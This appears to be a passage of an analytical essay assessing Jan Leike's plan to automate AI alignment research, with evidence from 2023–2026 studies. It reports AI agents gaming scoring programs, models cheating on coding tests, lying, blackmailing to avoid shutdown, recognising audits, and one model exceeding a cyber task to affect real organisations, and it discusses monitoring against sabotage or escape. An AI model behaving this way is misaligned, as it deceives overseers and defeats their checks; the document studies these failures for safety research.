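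Christiano thought neither problem was huge in 2023, and that AI could very plausibly produce a lot of research before takeover became a significant risk. He expected developers to combine both kinds of supervision and adjust the mix as evidence came in, which would require good measurements of whether a system could take over and whether it might try. Mowshowitz observed that employers already give up much of what their most capable people could do because they need to understand the work. But he thought tuning a messy mix of methods was a poor way to handle a problem that people had to get right on the first try.

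Christiano was unsure whether Leike favoured judging an AI's process or its results. In the interview with Filan, Leike leaned towards process, since he wanted people to rate each research suggestion as it came. He cited OpenAI work on mathematics in which rewarding every step of a solution worked better than rewarding only the final answer. He said it was very unclear whether this approach would stay competitive with training on results. If it does not, developers will have to choose between a weaker automated researcher and a riskier one.

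### The same system would speed up capabilities research

Leike acknowledged in the 2022 post that most day-to-day alignment work is ordinary machine learning. A system that could automate that work could also make AI more capable, perhaps very quickly. Mowshowitz worried that the project would amount to capabilities research, whatever the team intended.

Leike's main reply was that others would automate machine learning research whatever his team did. Mowshowitz called this an argument for deep pessimism. Both could be right. If automated research is coming anyway, a team should prepare to use it for alignment, but that is no reason to expect alignment to keep up.

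Leike told Filan that the capabilities research community was already large compared with the alignment community, so alignment would gain more if both benefited equally from automation. Whether that is true depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers. If automation makes everyone ten times as productive, they do the work of 10,000 and 1,000 people, and capabilities research keeps its ten-to-one lead. If each field instead gets 10,000 automated researchers, the totals are 11,000 and 10,100, and the lead almost disappears. Leike's argument works only in something like the second case, which depends on how companies divide their chips between the two fields.

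Leike thought automation would make it easier to divide resources better. Alignment research was short of skilled people, but once AI could do the work, a company could move chips to alignment whenever its alignment methods looked inadequate. He expected companies to have an incentive to do this, because each would want its AI aligned with it. This interchangeability alarmed Mowshowitz, and chips can also be moved away from alignment. He added that a company gets the benefits of building advanced AI first but bears only a small fraction of the harm if that AI kills everyone. OpenAI's later treatment of the Superalignment team's compute supports his doubt about relying on company incentives.

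Leike gave two reasons why capabilities might not race ahead immediately. Large training runs take months, so even if an AI found a better way to train its successor, people could use the existing system for alignment in the meantime. He also noted that the compute used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, but efficiency, which depends more on research, only every 16 months. At those rates, compute grows about 26-fold each time efficiency doubles, so faster research might matter less than it seems. Leike gave the second argument little weight because the trend might not continue and someone might discover a much better design.

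The team could also concentrate on tasks that help alignment more than capabilities, such as choosing better research projects. Leike thought better choices alone could make alignment work much more effective. But he admitted that choosing projects was probably the task he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment was in doubt.

### How quickly alignment gets harder

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, the 2023 forum post by a listener to Leike's interview with Filan, traces much of the disagreement to two questions: how capable an AI must be to do useful alignment research, and how hard that AI is to align compared with a superintelligence.

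The plan faces a chicken-and-egg problem, because building the automated researcher safely requires alignment, which people may need the researcher to solve. Starting with a weak researcher can break this circle, as a starter motor turns a car engine until it runs by itself. This helps only if the researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence, since otherwise people have two equally hard problems instead of one.

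The author thought the automated researcher was probably somewhat easier to align. Solving alignment seems a narrower goal than making humanity happy, and the AI would have to satisfy only a small team. But the goal might be no easier to specify if solving alignment requires solving hard philosophical problems. The cycle of improvement could also break down if the AI deceived its evaluators or resisted modification.

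The plan also depends on speed. The author guessed that weaker, safer systems might double researchers' productivity, whereas Leike had spoken of thousands of years of work every week. Even 1,000 years a week would require a 52,000-fold speed-up, with AI doing about 99.998% of the work. On the author's assumptions, the time people spend checking papers would limit the speed-up to 100-fold, or about two years of research a week.

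One commenter objected that aligning a single human-level automated researcher would not make a large group of them safe. One system might find an important security flaw every couple of months, but thousands of faster copies could find enough flaws to break into almost anything. Another participant replied that extra copies do more work but not much better work, so larger models are the greater worry. In the commenter's example, however, more work of the same quality is enough to create the danger.

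The discussion under the post also included a way to picture the disagreement as a graph, with an AI's capabilities along the bottom and the difficulty of aligning it up the side. In an easy world, the line rises slowly because more capable models naturally follow instructions and learn complex values. In a hard world, it rises quickly because greater capabilities make deception and self-preservation much more likely.

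Leike's plan works only if each generation of AI systems improves at alignment research at least as fast as the next generation becomes harder to align. If the difficulty rises slowly, people can get a lot of help from a roughly human-level system before alignment becomes too hard. If it rises quickly, a system may become hard to align before it becomes useful. Alignment research could then keep up only if people limited progress in capabilities. Leike's plan did not require such limits, and his team had no power to impose them.

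## What the evidence since 2023 says about the main disagreements

Leike told several critics that only experiments could settle their disagreements. Researchers have since run some of those experiments, including two in which AI agents did alignment research.

### Can people judge alignment research done by AI?

The Superalignment team produced the first evidence in December 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues published a study of weak-to-strong generalization. In the study, a weak model stood in for human supervisors and a strong model for a superhuman AI. They trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the supervisor's answers,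 it has recovered 15 of the 20 missing percentage points, a PGR of 0.75.

When GPT-4 was trained by a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to favour confident answers even when they contradicted the supervisor, which brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. Their methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which RLHF depends on. They also warned that a superhuman model might be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's.

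A program can calculate PGR, so researchers could use it to test an automated researcher directly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describes such a test. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a small model to tell which of two chat replies was better, using labels from an even smaller model. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

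The agents' real advantage was probably smaller, because they could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked and so fit their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new subjects, the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code. Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

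The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new loopholes when the researchers closed one. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the supervisor. Agents worked out some of the test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

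The researchers caught these tricks, however, and reported that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. One method, for example, kept only the training examples whose labels fitted patterns in the strong model's representation of the data. This supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least while people can follow the agents' ideas. Wen and colleagues expect the ideas to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results.

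In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved on to faults that developers want to remove from real products, such as deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each of ten faults, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to improve a small model's scores on three to five public tests without damaging its general abilities. For every fault, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

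Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had submitted ideas for, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods and keep the best of about 150 attempts, while each human idea was tested only once. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

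The trial closest to Leike's plan used one model to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score in an automated audit to 65%. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only ten faults.

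In all these experiments, the agents had a score to improve. The harder problem for Leike's plan is fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he admitted that his group had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it had focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He did not know why, but his best guess was that reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks for which the group had reliable answers.

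Leike did not think this would stop the plan, because researchers can score much of alignment research anyway. They can use PGR for weak-to-strong training, automated audits for the behaviour of finished models, and automated attacks for the safeguards around a model. If agents lack the "taste" to choose good projects, they can try many and repeat the most interesting experiments. Leike added that his team spent only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on taste. But if that fraction were 2% and people kept making those decisions, the gain would be at most 50-fold under the 1/(1 − f) formula.

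The evidence on whether agents need human taste is mixed. In the April study, agents did much better when people gave each one a different, vague starting point, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas. In the August study, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explained why success on scored tasks might not carry over to other alignment research. People find it easiest to judge research that tries to improve a number. They are fairly good at judging ordinary science, where they can repeat an experiment or check a proof. They have a much weaker record with conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting, where they mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them. Carlsmith thought that much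 alignment research was ordinary science, and that automating it could help people find better ways to judge the conceptual part. The 2026 experiments are good evidence about research that tries to improve a number, but very weak evidence about conceptual research.

Deciding whether the next model is safe involves a lot of conceptual judgement. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that people could get this badly wrong even if every agent were honest. Copies of one model share their training, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and hides the problem from every paper, the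 chance is at least one in ten.

A reader made a similar point in a comment on Leike's post. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. Leike suggested that models should replicate important results, which would catch accidental errors but might not catch a mistake that every copy of a model makes.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could help settle the question. Researchers could give agents a problem that people solved only after the agents' training data ended, then use the known answer to test whether non-experts, with AI help, can tell good work from bad. Another team could have an AI hide errors in papers and challenge reviewers to find them. Leike's case would be much stronger if reviewers found nearly all the errors, including those in conceptual arguments. If they missed far more errors in AI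 research than in human research, his critics would be right about the plan's main weakness.

### Does usefulness come before danger?

Leike's plan depends on a period in which models are useful for alignment research but not yet too dangerous to use. By his account, that period had begun by 2025. At the start of that year, people on his team wrote most of their research code by hand, and by the end Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly on its own, read most of the transcripts of models' behaviour and tested other models for misalignment. Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude could pass the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

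These tools were useful, but they did not yet multiply the team's output many times over. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep the tools. If 75 to 90 people with the tools can do the work of 100 without them, each person is about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive.

Later estimates are much higher, though they cover researchers across Anthropic. Anthropic reported that its code output had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities and risks, argued that researchers had plausibly become more than twice as productive overall, but some of his colleagues disagreed. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by autumn Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times. People are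 poor at estimating such gains, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The models' behaviour had looked much worse in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. This made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo. He later wrote that the memo had not aged well, because Anthropic's models improved greatly in automated audits between May and November. In these audits, one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too.

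Leike was most encouraged by how simple the remedies were. His colleagues added some training examples and adjusted the rewards, and the misbehaviour they had targeted in AI agents fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He acknowledged that it would be just as easy to train an evil version of Claude.

A model might also behave better in an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike thought this explained only a small part of the improvement at Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.5, his colleagues removed a dataset that had made the model more aware of being tested, and the finished model was less aware and less misaligned.

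Despite good audit scores in 2025, models still misbehaved seriously in 2026. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had left it connected to the internet, with its usual cyber safeguards turned off, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

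Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that current models were fairly well aligned. He was still very worried because developers had not yet faced the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems smarter than themselves. Leike largely agreed, writing that people could still read and understand what the models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work the same way once that changed.

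In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

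As Leike hoped, models in 2025 took over much of his team's routine work while they were still too limited to cause a catastrophe. But those limits disappear as models improve, and a full automated researcher has to be more capable than the 2025 models. The evidence therefore supports using AI for alignment research now much more strongly than it supports relying on a future model to do nearly all of it.

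A better test would use a model that can do most alignment research, including choosing projects. Researchers could train a copy of it to sabotage the work or escape, then see whether the company's monitoring stops it. If the monitoring reliably stopped it, the company could use models of that ability with some confidence. If less capable models could already defeat the monitoring, models would have become dangerous before they could do most of the research.

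### Does automation help alignment more than capabilities?

The best measurement so far is of capabilities. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

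Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the data, and was only 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

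Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated that researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better algorithms. If AI helps only with algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimated a tenfold gain in labour.

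That estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the gain Anthropic's staff reported. It is also about what Leike's plan would yield at 90% automation, which is well short of the 99% or more he wanted.

Automating the choice of experiments could raise the gain further. After the April study, Anthropic suggested that agents might make up for a lack of research taste by running many cheap experiments. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents that chose their own direction did as well as those given a researcher's idea. Both studies used tasks with a clear score. If agents could also choose well on tasks without one, Leike's hope of automating project choice would be more realistic, but the same ability would help capabilities researchers.

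Only the managers' poll estimates the gain to alignment work alone. It was informal and came a year before METR's assessment, so comparing its 1.1 to 1.3 times with the later tenfold figure would be unfair. The agent experiments show that some alignment work has become very cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher, but they did not measure how much the agents sped up an alignment team's work as a whole.

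There are good reasons to expect a smaller gain for alignment. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it, change the training and repeat. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as audits and weaker models, and judge what the results imply.

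Chen and colleagues also expect alignment research to slow down as it moves to harder faults. Their agents trained each model for about half an hour, so 48 hours of continuous training would allow at most 96 trials. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on a task for two days, 48 hours allows only one trial. Running more copies in parallel would help only if the company provided enough chips.

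Leike had argued that a company could move chips to alignment research whenever that research fell behind. Carlsmith regarded too little time and too little investment as extremely serious ways for the plan to fail, and OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team is an example of too little investment. In January 2026, Leike warned that automated research might speed up capabilities so much that it left little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

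An outside assessor with METR's level of access could measure whether AI tools help alignment research as much as capabilities research. It could give alignment and capabilities teams projects of similar size, with and without AI tools, and have independent experts check the results several months later. The alignment projects would have to include fuzzy tasks, since leaving them out would make alignment look easier to automate than it is. If alignment gained at least as much as capabilities, that would directly support Leike's argument. If capabilities gained more, companies would have to devote a growing share of their people and chips to alignment to keep it from falling further behind.
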